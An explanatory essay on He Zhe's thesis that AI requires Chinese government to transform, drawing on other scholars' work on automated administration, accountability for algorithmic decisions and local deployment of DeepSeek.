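# He Zhe on how government must change in the age of AI

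## Who He Zhe is and the system of government the articles address

He Zhe (何哲) is a Chinese scholar of government who studies how information technology, especially artificial intelligence, changes how a state runs. Since 2016 He Zhe has argued in Chinese public-administration journals that AI forces changes in how the state organises its offices, how orders and reports move through them, how public services reach people and what civil servants do. The Chinese term for change on this scale is government transformation (政府转型), which means new structures, functions and staffing, not just new tools in existing offices. The main question about the articles is whether AI requires that much change or only better tools.

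### Post and research

He Zhe's 2025 commentary in the journal *E-Government* lists its author as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the state governance department of the Central Party School (National Academy of Governance) in Beijing. The author note is on the page where another contributor, Qiu Lin (邱林), discusses the same subject in *DeepSeek*. The note also lists the public grant for academic research that supported the work, National Social Science Fund project 21BZZ041, on the new information technology revolution and change in the state governance system. This is a "general" project, a grade the fund awards alongside "key" and "major" ones.

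State governance (国家治理) is the official Chinese term for how party and state institutions together run the country. In *论新时代中国特色社会主义国家治理理论体系的构建* ("On constructing a theoretical system of socialist state governance with Chinese characteristics in the new era"), He Zhe (何哲, 2024) treats it as a new field of study, separate from political science, sociology, economics and public administration. According to the abstract, the field takes the state's viewpoint and serves the country's development. Its central problem is how the Communist Party leads all public institutions and keeps adjusting the relations between government, market and society to raise living standards, strengthen the country and achieve national rejuvenation.

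The abstract sets five tasks for a theory of this kind: to hold to Marxist principles, inherit traditional Chinese thought on governing, borrow from other civilisations, solve practical problems as they come up, and deal with the opportunities and challenges that new technical and social conditions bring. Only the last task involves technology. Party leadership is therefore a premise of the field as He Zhe defines it. How to arrange the institutions under that leadership remains open, and the work on AI addresses that question.

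### The Central Party School

The Central Party School dates from 1933 and trains the Communist Party's senior and middle-ranking officials. The National Academy of Governance opened in 1994 under the State Council, China's cabinet, to train senior and middle-ranking civil servants. The two were still separate when He Zhe's first article on AI and government came out in 2016. They merged in 2018, and one institution now carries both names.

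Under Article 2 of the revised regulations on party schools, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), a party school is at once a school for the Party's leading officials, a department of the Party committee, a research body and a think tank. Its students include party and government leaders, civil servants, heads of state-owned enterprises and promising younger officials, and it awards postgraduate degrees. The central school in Beijing takes officials of provincial and ministerial rank, those one tier below, and younger people the Party has picked for promotion.

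Below it are party schools in every province, prefecture and county. Further articles of the same regulations, published in Zhaotong Ribao (2025), require party committees to count training in an official's appraisal and treat it as an important basis for appointment and promotion. Serving leaders must teach at least 20 per cent of the hours in the main courses. A scholarly chapter, *The political socialisation of cadres in party schools*, identifies political loyalty and administrative ability as two qualities that mattered in officials under Mao and still matter under Xi Jinping. He Zhe writes about how offices should work, which falls mostly under administrative ability.

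Under the regulations, the schools are to study major theoretical and practical questions and advise party committees and governments. Their advice is not binding, and a professor's journal article is not government policy. Some of their scholars do address the top leadership. Seven from the central school lectured at five of the 57 group study sessions that the Politburo, the Party's leading body, held between 2002 and the start of 2010.

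Government offices must follow official policy, but they do not have to act on He Zhe's articles. In 2017 the General Office of the State Council issued numbered guidelines that required county governments and prefecture-level departments to move their websites onto a provincial platform or an approved municipal one. Huang Huang (黄璜, 2020), in *数字政府* ("Digital government"), reports that by June 2019 China had 15,143 government websites, 77 per cent fewer than in December 2015, though some of that fall may have come before the guidelines.

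He Zhe writes as an insider. Article 4 of the regulations opens with the principle that party schools "bear the Party's surname", meaning that politics is part of all their work. An article by one of their professors is some evidence of what people inside the system can discuss in print. Showing that the government has adopted an idea requires separate evidence, from government documents or from what offices do.

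### The two journals

The 2016 article appeared in *Administration Reform* (行政管理改革), and the 2025 commentary in *E-Government* (电子政务), whose name is also the ordinary Chinese term for using computers and networks in government work. Both are Chinese-language journals on public administration and how to reform it.

Researchers on digital government read these journals. Huang Huang, a vice-dean of Peking University's School of Government, cites two articles from *Administration Reform*, a 2018 one on what Guangdong province had tried and a 2020 one on digital government and the modernisation of state governance. Huang also cites articles from *E-Government*, ranging from a 2005 one on computers and the changing functions of government to a 2019 one on the difficulties facing a digital government strategy. Such subjects are also directly useful to officials who run digital government programmes,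 though citations are evidence only of academic readers.

*E-Government* publishes short signed commentaries as well as research articles. He Zhe's 2025 piece is a commentary in a feature on DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks). The next piece in the feature is by Qiu Lin, who teaches psychology, communication and public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It forecasts governments in which a few people supervise AI civil servants. Commentaries like these are informed opinion and deserve less weight as evidence than a study based on data.

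### Bureaucratic hierarchy

He Zhe expects AI to change the bureaucratic hierarchy (科层制), in which offices are ranked, orders pass down, reports pass up, and written rules fix each post's duties.

For example, a man applies for a permit to open a noodle shop. A clerk at the counter checks his papers against a list, enters the application in a register and sends the file up to the section head, who compares the kitchen plan with the rules and writes a recommendation. The bureau approves or refuses the application and sends its decision back down to the counter.

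This chain is slow, but it does four jobs. It passes information to the head of the bureau, who never sees the shop, only what two people lower down have put in the file. It divides the work, so the clerk needs to know only the list, not all the regulations. It checks decisions, because the section head can catch the clerk's mistake or favour to a cousin. It also assigns responsibility, because if the kitchen burns down a month later, the signatures in the file show who let it open.

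Critics tend to focus on the drawbacks of hierarchy. Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025), in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* ("Adaptive governance by government in the age of AI"), start from the common premise that governing through the hierarchy is a "command and control" model, too rigid and too slow to respond to the sudden shocks of a technological revolution. The noodle shop example shows that this premise is incomplete, because the second reading that delays the applicant by a week is also the check on the clerk. Anyone who wants to remove the delay has to say what will check the clerk instead.

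A different problem arises between one hierarchy and the next. The shop may also need approval from a fire office and a tax office, each with its own chain of ranks and its own computers. Huang Huang traces the problem to the departments' early systems, because each department wrote its existing procedure into software to suit its own managers and organised its data accordingly. The result was "data islands" that could not easily exchange anything. Before its reform, Guangdong's 55 provincial departments had 44 separate computing units with 745 posts between them.

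Zhejiang province responded with a reform under the slogan "at most one visit" (最多跑一次). The applicant submits everything once, and the system sends each department the part it needs. This helps the owner of the noodle shop, but it does not by itself remove any ranks from the departments, and authority still runs up and down within each one. Huang Huang, who is sympathetic to these reforms, still calls the hierarchy the mainstream form of organisation.

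Huang Huang distinguishes three ways computing can change a government. It can make an existing office more capable, get offices to act together, or rebuild the organisation and the rules it rests on. There are many examples of the first two, but the third is mostly prospective, and Huang Huang connects it with "electronic agents" that would handle public business partly or wholly by themselves. He Zhe's claim that AI forces government to transform is about this third kind of change, so it needs stronger support than evidence that computers have made offices faster.

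### Three stages of computing in Chinese government

Chinese offices had used computers for decades before anyone proposed that AI would transform them. Huang Huang divides this history into three stages, using major policy documents to set the boundaries.

The stage of government informatisation (政府信息化) ran from the late 1970s to 2002. At first the state used computers for scientific calculation in fields such as electric power, earthquakes, weather and population, which had little to do with administration. From the mid-1980s the central government set up national information systems in more than ten sectors that the economy depended on, including finance and the railways. The "Three Golden Projects" (Golden Card, Golden Customs and Golden Bridge) followed in 1993, and a campaign to put government bodies online followed in 1999.

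E-government (电子政务) became official policy in 2002, when the central leadership issued guidance on building it, and Huang Huang dates the end of this stage to 2017. The stated aim was to change the functions of government, especially to make administration cheaper and more efficient. Until about 2009, most of the effort went into large systems that each served one area of government work, such as the "twelve golden" projects, and into shared databases of people and companies that the planners never completed. Government accounts on Weibo and WeChat, two social media platforms, came next, along with the first talk of smart cities and open data. After 2012 the central leadership took a closer interest, and in 2014 it created a leading group for cybersecurity and informatisation, headed by Xi Jinping. From 2015 to 2017 the government linked a campaign to cut red tape with the slogan "Internet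 Plus", and moved both public services and the supervision of business online.

Digital government (数字政府), the stage that began in 2018, means a government reorganised around shared data and platforms. Guizhou, Guangdong and Zhejiang led this change. Guangdong abolished the computing units inside its departments and gave their administrative powers to one data agency. It gave the technical work to a company owned jointly by state telecoms operators and leading technology firms. Huang Huang thought it too early to tell whether this would work.

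Common platforms also let a government reuse parts it already has, such as online forms, payment and face recognition. Zhejiang worked with the technology company Alibaba to build a system this way for managing the Covid-19 epidemic in 48 hours. That is impressive, but it shows how fast a government can build software, not how it makes decisions.

The dates are only a rough guide to changes in practice, because they follow the vocabulary of central policy. A Chinese scholar had used the phrase "digital government" in the title of an article as early as 2001, and at the end of 2019 the *People's Daily* archive still held more than a thousand news reports that mentioned e-government, against 61 for digital government. The scheme also dates from 2020, before large language models came into general use. Huang Huang describes the "intelligent" government of the third stage as based on machine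 learning from large stores of data, which lets machines begin to support decisions as well as routine management.

On this timeline, 2016 falls near the end of the e-government stage, in the "Internet Plus" years, when offices were putting forms and services online, largely within their existing procedures. The central leadership did not list AI among the country's "new infrastructure" until the end of 2018, about two years after He Zhe's first article on the subject. The article also came out before digital government became a national policy term. It was a forecast about offices that, for the most part, had only just moved their services online.

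Publication details, in order of date:

- **2016:** "人工智能时代的政府适应与转型" (Government adaptation and transformation in the age of artificial intelligence), *Administration Reform* (行政管理改革), no. 8.
- **2024:** "论新时代中国特色社会主义国家治理理论体系的构建" (On constructing a theoretical system of socialist state governance with Chinese characteristics in the new era), *Journal of the Tianjin Party School* (中共天津市委党校学报), vol. 26, no. 4, pp. 35–45.
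- **2025:** commentary in the feature "DeepSeek突破背后的人工智能发展与治理变革" (AI development and governance change behind the DeepSeek breakthrough), *E-Government* (电子政务), ending on p. 14.

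## The 2016 article: why AI requires government to adapt

He Zhe argues in the 2016 article "Government adaptation and transformation in the age of artificial intelligence" that AI requires change in the structure of the state, the bureaucratic hierarchy, the delivery of public services and the work of civil servants. Only this thesis is attributed to He Zhe here. The mechanisms, evidence and practical steps come from other scholars, and He Zhe's own may differ.

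The title pairs adaptation (适应) with transformation, a larger change whose necessity is disputed. Adaptation can mean as little as an office learning to use a new tool, and few people would dispute that AI requires that much.

### What AI could do in 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, but it could only play Go. Other systems of the time recognised faces or turned speech into text, and each had to be trained for its own task. A government could automate a step in its work if programmers wrote the rule into code or trained a system for that step. No system could take an unfamiliar permit file, compare it with the regulations and draft a reasoned recommendation, which large language models now do.

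Hu and colleagues treat AlphaGo and ChatGPT as part of one accelerating trend. They say technology used to bring one change every ten years and now brings an upheaval every three. These figures are rhetorical rather than measured, but the direction is right. The acceleration matters for judging the 2016 article, because its claim about the whole of government went well beyond what AI could do that year.

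### State structure

AI can change the structure of a state by moving authority towards whoever holds the data and the models. Suppose a welfare office pays benefits according to a score from a model that a company built. The office still signs the decision, but the people who chose the model's data and set the cut-off have already made part of it, and they may work outside the office or outside the government.

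Hu and colleagues see this as a danger. They argue that growing algorithmic power and data monopolies rebuild the authority to govern and could produce a "technological Leviathan" (技术利维坦). They want flexible legislation and new forms of organisation to loosen the hierarchy, and they want fairness, transparency and human needs to limit efficiency. They also hold that China has already absorbed technology into its system of state governance, so technology now drives social change from inside.

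Governments do depend on suppliers. Kang Jingtao and Wang Tong (2024) point out in *人工智能赋能数字政府建设的安全风险及应对策略研究* ("Security risks of AI-enabled digital government and how to respond") that governments buy this technology or form partnerships with companies instead of producing it themselves, and then pool people's addresses, telephone numbers, family circumstances, health records, property and biometric data. Kang and Wang also worry that foreign firms dominate the basic technology, though this has become somewhat less of a concern since DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong models of their own.

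None of this shows that AI by itself makes a state reorganise. Guangdong did change its structure by creating a single data agency, but the agency dealt with problems that ordinary databases had caused. The pressure for such reforms predates AI, though AI may add to it.

### Bureaucratic hierarchy

Middle ranks exist partly to condense files for the head of an office. If a machine can condense the files, the office may need fewer of those ranks.

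*AI大模型驱动的智慧政府* ("Intelligent government driven by large AI models") makes this argument about today's models. According to its abstract, automated procedures and linked data cut surplus administrative layers and improve work across departments. This is plausible, but the best evidence would be a count of a real department's ranks before and after it adopted a model, and a record of who took over the checking that the lost ranks used to do.

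*人工智能治理* ("Governance by artificial intelligence") predicts instead that the ranks may survive while the way they control people changes. In a traditional office, an official obeys because a superior gives an order. When AI monitors the work continuously, the official complies because the system examines every step. The abstract describes this as a shift from "domination and obedience" to "examination and discipline". A government could therefore change a good deal while its organisation chart stays the same.

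Peng Bo (2020), a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives the most developed reasons for doubt in *技术治理的限度及其转型* ("The limits of technical governance and its transformation"). Peng does not name He Zhe and is not replying to the 2016 article. The paper is about technical governance (技术治理), which means governing with the help of any technology, including databases, sensors and AI. Peng argues that technology strengthens what an administration already does well but cannot by itself fix its built-in defects.

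Peng adapts a scheme by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to sort public tasks in two ways. The first is whether a task is "treatment", which deals with a problem everyone can see, or "prevention", which deals with one that may never appear. The second is whether it involves few decisions or very many. Peng then judges whether technology helps with gathering information, turning messy matters into categories and figures, handling cases automatically and managing in fine detail.

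| Task | Peng's examples | Gathering information | Categories and figures | Automatic handling | Detailed management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale treatment | Exchange rates, industrial policy | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Large-scale treatment | Traffic order, firework bans | Helps | Helps | Little help | Little help |
| Small-scale prevention | Universities, development strategy | Helps | Little help | Little help | Little help |
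| Large-scale prevention | Disease control, community safety, waste sorting | Little help | Little help | Little help | Little help |

These ratings are Peng's judgements, argued from examples, and not measurements. The categories are also loose, since Peng's text gives waste sorting as an example of treatment but the table puts it under large-scale prevention.

The explanation behind the ratings is stronger than the ratings themselves. Technology helps where the trouble is a lack of information or of hands. Once a system is running, one more case costs almost nothing. Cameras and drones let officials see places they could not visit, and databases give them more to go on when they decide. But Peng identifies three defects that have other causes:

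- **Departments pursue their own interests.** Their goals are vague and they protect their own ground. More information does not correct this, because ignorance did not cause it, and a department may bend the new system to its own purposes.
- **Superiors cannot measure good work.** Where results depend on many things at once, no single standard tells a good official from a poor one. Administrations respond by adding indicators. Peng reports neighbourhood offices with fifty or sixty ledgers and dozens of electronic systems, and community services broken down into thousands of data fields.
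- **Higher levels can watch but not solve.** Better monitoring tells a city government more about a neighbourhood. The city can still issue only general instructions, and the people on the spot have to find the answer, sometimes by methods with no technology in them.

A model could read the noodle shop's application in seconds. But if the fire office wants to keep its separate approval, faster reading gives it no reason to give that up.

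Large language models weaken part of Peng's case. They can process complaints in residents' own words, so an office no longer has to fit every matter into a data field before a computer can use it. That could improve the bottom row of the table, at least for gathering information. They do much less to fix the three defects, which concern interests, standards and authority.

He Zhe and Peng can both be right, because AI may require a government to transform and the government may still fail to do so. Peng's argument refutes only the stronger claim that AI will flatten the hierarchy on its own, which He Zhe's thesis does not depend on. But the thesis does not answer Peng. To do so, it would have to identify who can make a department surrender its powers and why that person would want to. In Guangdong, a reform of the provincial government, rather than software, made departments surrender theirs.

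### Public service delivery

The change in public services is that applicants get decisions without an official handling each case. According to Kang and Wang, programmers turn the facts of a case and the rules that apply to it into code, which then runs by itself.

Chinese government offices had begun moving toward the use of AI before 2016. In 2009 Nanjing's environmental protection bureau developed a system to help its staff decide penalties where the law left them a choice. In 2014 Tianjin's legislature used a commercial platform to help draft local laws. Both systems assisted officials, who still made the decisions.

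Two later cases went further, and they show that He Zhe was right about the direction of change and that it came quickly. In 2017, the Guangxi region put a system online that handled 12 kinds of administrative approval and the supervision that follows approval. In 2020, Shanghai's Hongkou district opened a module for processing without human intervention on its channel of the city's single website for government services.

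The two cases give the larger thesis only limited support. Twelve kinds of approval are a small part of what a regional government decides. Kang and Wang mention both systems as signs of progress but give no waiting times, error rates or numbers of appeals, so the cases show that automatic approval exists but not how well it works. They also mention no office that closed, merged or lost a rank as a result. Adding a module to an existing website is adaptation rather than transformation. Guangxi's system comes a little closer to transformation because it joins approval and supervision, though joining them in software does not require joining the offices.

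Kang and Wang's tests for what to automate explain why the early cases were narrow. A decision is suitable if its outcome is highly certain, the facts are clear, technology can easily capture the evidence and the law is plain. It should also either leave the official no discretion or grant a benefit instead of imposing a burden, and it should not affect the rights and interests of the person concerned. Read strictly, that last test would exclude almost every permit, since a refusal affects the applicant. A looser reading makes more sense, under which a machine may approve an application but a person must review it before it is refused.

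A machine could register the noodle shop's business name under these tests. Approving the kitchen is harder, because somebody has to judge whether an odd layout is still safe. Kang and Wang fear that automated administration will apply rules mechanically in such cases, without the allowances a sensible official makes. They also fear for the right to be heard. When a traffic camera issues the penalty, the notice may arrive so late that the driver has no real chance to explain.

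Large language models have widened the range of tasks machines can handle, and central policy has responded. *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation* (Lin, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has issued a guideline on using large models across government operations. The guideline sets standards for how offices should adopt the models, aiming to improve services, decisions and efficiency while ensuring safety and compliance. Because it deals with adding models to existing work, it fits the idea of AI as a better tool more easily than the idea of a new kind of government.

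### The work of civil servants

If machines decide routine cases, the officials who used to decide them need other work or lose their posts. *人工智能治理* goes furthest, predicting that AI, brought in for efficiency, will remove the value of many posts and call into question the purpose of people in a bureaucratic hierarchy. It predicts that the officials who remain will produce knowledge and defend values.

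The prediction fits some posts better than others. A machine can take over all the work of the clerk who checks the noodle shop's papers against a list, and only part of the section head's. It can compare the plan with the rules, but someone must still decide what to do when the rules did not foresee the case, and answer for the result.

Kang and Wang show why that second duty is hard to hand over. Traditionally, an official makes a decision about a citizen and is responsible for it. Automation puts a device between the two. If the device makes a mistake and the citizen loses money, it is no longer obvious who should pay.

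They place most of the responsibility on the government. An agency decides whether, when and how to use a system, so it is responsible for those decisions and for supervising the system afterwards. The supplier is liable to the agency for faulty software and may have to pay damages, lose the contract or be put on a procurement blacklist. When third parties are harmed, Chinese courts mainly rely on existing rules on product liability and on the fault of the user. This division is workable, but to supervise a system, an agency needs people who understand both the software and the law.

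The experience of the neighbourhood offices Peng describes suggests that AI may not reduce officials' tasks overall. Staff there had to fill in more forms because their superiors used technology to ask for more information. Whether AI saves officials' time depends on whether their superiors use the time it frees to make new demands.

### From forecast to reform

A forecast that AI will empty a post does not show that a government should abolish it. That recommendation needs a further reason, such as evidence that nobody depended on the checks the post provided. He Zhe's four changes are also forecasts, and each needs a further reason before it can become part of a programme of reform. Kang and Wang's proposals and Peng's can be combined into one possible order of steps.

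Kang and Wang propose that the government first sort its uses of AI by risk, an approach they borrow from the European Union. It would ban uses that threaten basic rights or lives, strictly review high-risk uses before they begin, and require openness about the rest. An agency would check a system's security before buying it. It would then monitor the system in use and change the rules as problems appeared, a method that Kang and Wang call agile governance (敏捷治理). They say this method does not need borrowed experience, which seems inconsistent with their advice to base the assessment of AI on the performance reviews that governments already run.

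Reorganisation would come next, and Peng offers more on this. Departments would work through shared platforms that none of them owns. Each would have to keep a public record of how it had handled a problem, which it could not delete or alter. Lower levels would get a say in the technology that their superiors use to monitor them, and a fixed list of duties would stop higher offices from passing down extra work. Residents would help to judge the results, so that officials no longer answered only to their superiors.

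Officials would still make the decisions that call for discretion, hear objections and take responsibility throughout. They would also keep the practical local knowledge that Peng thinks no set of indicators can replace.

Most of Kang and Wang's steps leave the offices as they are and add review, supervision and liability. Peng's steps change the relations between offices, which is much closer to what He Zhe means by transformation, but they address defects older than AI. The best case for He Zhe's word "transformation" is where the two kinds of steps overlap. When a machine makes a decision that two people used to make, the second person's check disappears, and the government has to build a new one. AI directly creates this need, which calls for new functions and new staff, though not necessarily fewer ranks.

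### How later authors cite the article

A 2020 paper from Jishou University cites the article among references that mostly concern the risks AI poses to jobs, privacy, security and political life. The paper also cites a 2018 article in which He Zhe asks whether AI will produce a new despotism.

Chen Weiguang (2017), a scholar of global economic governance at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, had already cited the 2016 article in a note to *关于人工智能治理问题的若干思考* ("Some thoughts on the governance of AI"). In the abstract, Chen describes AI as a disruptive technology whose harms need thorough assessment in advance, and calls for governance at several levels, including Chinese participation in writing international rules.

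Both works therefore cite He Zhe in a debate about controlling AI, whereas the article is about how AI affects government offices. Neither Peng's work nor Kang and Wang's, which are the most directly relevant to that subject, cites the article. Two citations are too few to measure its influence, but they show that it had readers outside public administration within about a year.

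## The 2016 and 2017 follow-up articles: can machines manage people?

When a machine decides a case that officials used to decide, someone must still be responsible for the result. Who that should be is a question of administrative ethics (行政伦理), the study of officials' duties to the public and who is responsible for their decisions. Three further articles, one from late 2016 and two from 2017, may be He Zhe's, but their authorship and contents are unconfirmed, and no argument below comes from them. Other scholars have studied this question in detail, and their answers are relevant to He Zhe's thesis that AI requires government to transform.

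### How officials and machines share a decision

Zhang Xuefan and Jiang Zhongnan (2022), in *公共行政的数字阴影* ("The digital shadow of public administration"), distinguish three arrangements:

- A human controls each step ("man in the loop"). The system cannot act until an official authorises it.
- A human decides from the system's output ("man on the loop"). The official no longer runs the procedure, but reads the result and makes the decision.
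- No human decides ("man out of the loop"). People design the procedure, and the system then gathers the information, chooses the action and carries it out.

Traffic penalties issued automatically from camera images are an everyday example of a decision made without a human. Supporters of automating such decisions argue that a machine can process more data than a person and leaves no room for bribes or incompetence. But automation works only if the facts are accurate, the goals are clear and the designers have specified an action for every situation.

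Welfare is an obvious candidate. Liu Te, Zheng Yueping and Cao Mengbing (2024), in *算法行政* ("Algorithmic administration"), review 58 English-language papers on algorithms in government. One of these, by Janssen and Kuk, sorts such systems by how automated and how complex they are. It rates customs checks low on both, immigration as complex but not very automated, and welfare as highly automated but not complex. The rules for many benefits are simple, and may consist of an income limit and an asset limit, but the facts about a household are less so, because they may be out of date or hard to put in a form.

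### A refused welfare claim

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses her job as a cleaner and applies for income support. The welfare office's system checks her name against tax, bank and property records, finds a flat worth more than the asset limit and refuses the claim within a minute. She sold the flat last year, but the property registry never recorded the sale.

No official looked at the claim, but several people made choices that led to the refusal. Legislators set the asset limit. The head of the welfare office let the system refuse claims without review and treated the registry as proof. A supplier's programmers wrote the code that matched the records, and someone at the registry missed the sale. Liu and colleagues report that algorithms make it less clear whether public managers, designers or citizens are responsible. In this case, each person can plausibly blame another.

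*Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* argues that robots cannot bear responsibility, so humans bear all of it. This rules out blaming the system but leaves open which human is responsible. The best candidate is the head of the welfare office, who could have required an official to review every refusal. This fits Kang and Wang's view that an agency is responsible for when and how it uses a system.

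Whether the office can give reasons for the refusal depends on how the system is designed. If the system applies written rules, the office can trace the refusal to the property record, and the woman can show that the record is wrong. If the system scores claimants on patterns in past cases, the office may only be able to say that people like her often turned out to be ineligible.

Zhang and Jiang use the phrase "the end of theory" for the attitude that accepts such answers, in which officials rely on correlations that work and stop asking about causes. This is harmless when software tells a traveller the best time to buy a plane ticket. But a welfare claimant needs a reason, because she cannot contest a correlation. The supplier may make matters worse by withholding details of the software as a trade secret.

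In principle, the welfare office can reverse the refusal. Zhang and Jiang describe a real American case that shows how this can fail. The authorities revoked a person's licence because of a face recognition error, and the person had to go through a long dispute with the department to prove their identity and get the licence back.

Zhang and Jiang blame the officials' lack of authority, not malice or neglect. The officials could not change the system's decision because the system held far more data than they did. An official who overrode it without strong proof risked being accused of abusing power, but the usual limits on what officials may see kept them from the data that could have proved the mistake. Even officials who recognised the mistake could only ask the victim for more documents.

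The clerk at the welfare counter could be in the same position. The clerk may believe the woman and still have to send her away to find the contract of sale. She then has to correct the office's mistake while she has no income.

### Whether a human reviewer solves the problem

The obvious remedy is to have an official review each refusal before it takes effect, and the public would probably welcome this. In an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, which Liu and colleagues summarise, people judged a procedure fairest when an algorithm assisted and humans were heavily involved. But the experiment measured perceived fairness, and a procedure that seems fair can still reject valid claims.

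Other papers in the review give reasons to doubt that a reviewer would catch the mistake. Hartmann and Wenzelburger studied local justice authorities that used risk scores, and found that the scores let decision-makers avoid blame by shifting responsibility to the software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that officials tend to follow an algorithm selectively, when its prediction matches a stereotype they hold. Long reliance on a system can also weaken the expertise officials need to check it.

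A reviewer who signs every refusal therefore adds little. To act as a check, the reviewer needs access to the records behind the decision and the authority to change it. The office also has to protect reviewers who override the system in good faith and turn out to be wrong, because otherwise it is always safer for them to agree with the machine.

### Errors that a single appeal does not reveal

Appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong. Zhang and Jiang give the example of Street Bump, an app in Boston that used sensors in drivers' phones to find potholes, so that the city could repair the worst roads first. By their account, repair money went mostly to roads around wealthy areas, because more phones there sent in data. It would have been easy to hold budget officials to account if they had openly chosen to favour the rich, but the data seemed neutral, which hid the same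 result.

People also change their behaviour to score well on a measure. American education authorities used a statistical system to score how much schools and teachers improved their pupils' results, and some states required schools with poor scores to close. Maths and reading were easy to score, so schools put their resources into those subjects and neglected others.

Maryland state police deliberately manipulated the settings of a data-mining program so that it labelled 53 peaceful anti-war activists as terrorists, and the activists then faced extra checks in daily life. The police could present the label as the program's finding, although they had chosen the settings.

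Problems like this require audits. A welfare office could count its refusals by district and by the record that caused them, and check a sample by hand. If many refusals came from unrecorded property sales, the office would see the pattern long before enough claimants appealed to reveal it.

Liu and colleagues collect several such proposals. Governments would assess a system's effects before using it and would not use untested "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect. Neutral experts would evaluate the models, and an independent central body could force agencies to disclose how they use them. Private suppliers would meet the same standards of openness as the government. *Can machines do the work of civil servants?* (2025), a press comment on the Chinese University of Hong Kong's website, adds that ethics committees would audit government AI and humans would make the final decision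 in complex cases. These proposals are sensible, but they are not backed by trials showing how many wrongful decisions they prevent.

### Machines that manage officials

Machines can also manage the people who work in an office. Mao Qingduo (毛庆铎, 2024), in *人工智能治理*, predicts that constant examination by AI will replace obedience to a superior. According to the abstract, AI appeals to bureaucracies because it comes close to pure instrumental rationality, finding the most efficient way to reach a given goal. It makes up for the irrationality of individual officials, flaws in the organisation and the efficiency lost to rigid rules.

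The review by Liu and colleagues contains evidence that this outcome is not inevitable. Meijer and colleagues identified two patterns in case studies. In an "algorithmic cage", the system standardises work, centralises decisions and tightens control over staff, while in an "algorithmic colleague" pattern it supports professional judgement and gives information specialists more discretion. Which pattern emerged depended on social norms and how each organisation understood its system, not on the technology. Mao's prediction may well come true in offices that already want tighter control, but it does not follow from AI alone.

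Mao also expects the remaining officials to defend values, which is hard to reconcile with the licence case. The officials there might have seen that the result was wrong, but they had no power to act on it. Constant examination would make it harder for officials to defend values, because every departure from the system's answer would leave a record that a superior could question.

The problem predates AI, and Zhang and Jiang build on what the American scholar Robert Denhardt called the "shadow of organization" in 1981. Officials have an excuse for a bad result if they followed procedure, but they have reason to fear punishment for breaking it even when the result is good. If officials are to defend values, their employers have to give them the right to depart from the system and accept that they will sometimes use that right badly.

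### Whether government must change to fit the technology

Zhang and Jiang do not discuss He Zhe, but their central argument challenges the claim that AI requires government to transform. They describe two views of technology. In the first, technology is a tool that officials must use within existing law and procedure. In the second, the structure of government is a human design that should adapt as technology advances. He Zhe's thesis is a version of the second view.

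Both views are reasonable, and governments often hold both, but together they are circular. The structure is supposed to control the technology to prevent abuse, while the technology is supposed to update the structure, so the technology helps design the structure that controls it.

An official who strictly follows legal procedure often has no legal basis for trying a new method. If the government makes an exception for trials, it creates a gap in accountability, and conduct that the law should forbid can pass as innovation.

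Zhang and Jiang conclude that technological progress cannot settle what a government ought to do, so the ethical judgement has to come first. They add that experience cannot resolve the dispute either, because after any failure some people blame the technology and others blame the rules. This second claim is too strong, because comparing welfare offices that let clerks override refusals with offices that do not would show which group wrongly refused more people. They are right, though, that experience leaves the ethical question open, since the comparison would not show how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal.

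Mao is closer to He Zhe, writing in the abstract that public governance will need to adapt to the development of AI. Liu and colleagues are in between, as they see government by algorithm as a new form of organisation that grows out of the traditional bureaucracy and strengthens it without replacing it.

Zhang and Jiang recommend wider participation in decisions to address conflicts between the organisation and its staff. For conflicts over the purpose of technology, they recommend that formal institutions state the values officials must serve. In the welfare case, a law could forbid taking away anyone's basic income through a decision that no official can explain or reverse. The office would then have to buy or build a system that met this condition, and give clerks the training and authority to apply it. These changes could be large, but they would follow from the claimant's legal rights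 rather than from what AI can do.

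## Large language models: the articles of 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released its large language model ChatGPT in November 2022. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2023), a state research institute, described such models as a move from perceiving and understanding the world to creating it. In *The Shaping and Impact of Next Generation Artificial General Intelligence on National Governance Paradigms* (2025), Yu Nanping and Huang Hao date the era of general-purpose AI (通用人工智能) from ChatGPT. This term is looser than the English "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that matches people at nearly all mental work. He Zhe's 2025 commentary uses the Chinese term both for large models and for the society people will build on them.

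The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 prompted the commentary. R1 is an open model, so a government office can run a copy on state computers instead of sending citizens' files to a company. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders responded by encouraging local governments to deploy AI faster and by promising new AI laws. By 2025, government offices were installing the kind of machine that had been only a forecast in 2016. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes local agencies adopting the model without waiting for the central government to do so.

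### An electricity grid for AI

On the last page of the commentary, He Zhe predicts that people and devices will draw on AI much as they draw on the electricity grid today. He Zhe calls this efficient and almost inevitable. Companies would compete to supply the service, and their technical standards would gradually converge, first among the companies and then at national level, into a single specification for the computing network.

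On this model, a welfare office would not need its own AI computers, just as it does not need its own power station. If every supplier followed the same specification, the office could change supplier without rewriting its software. It would also have less need for its own computing unit, like the 44 that Guangdong's departments ran before that province's reform.

The comparison with electricity has limits. Power stations all deliver the same current, but two models may give the same claimant different answers even if offices connect to both through a common specification. An electricity meter records only how much power a household used, whereas a request to a model may contain the household's whole file. A government that joined such a grid would need rules on what the supplier may keep, and someone to test each model on the office's own cases before switching to it.

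The outcome is also not as close to inevitable as He Zhe suggests. Open models make it cheaper for an office to run its own, and Qiu Lin, in the next piece in the feature, expects every department to do so. Shenzhen tried something in between in February 2025, when it put R1 on its government cloud and offered it to all its agencies, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025).

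One Shenzhen district, Longgang, set up a similar arrangement for itself. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), in a fact sheet for legislators visiting Shenzhen, describes a shared base of Chinese-made models that serves five areas of work:

- running the city;
- government services;
- services to businesses;
- residents' complaints and requests;
- office work.

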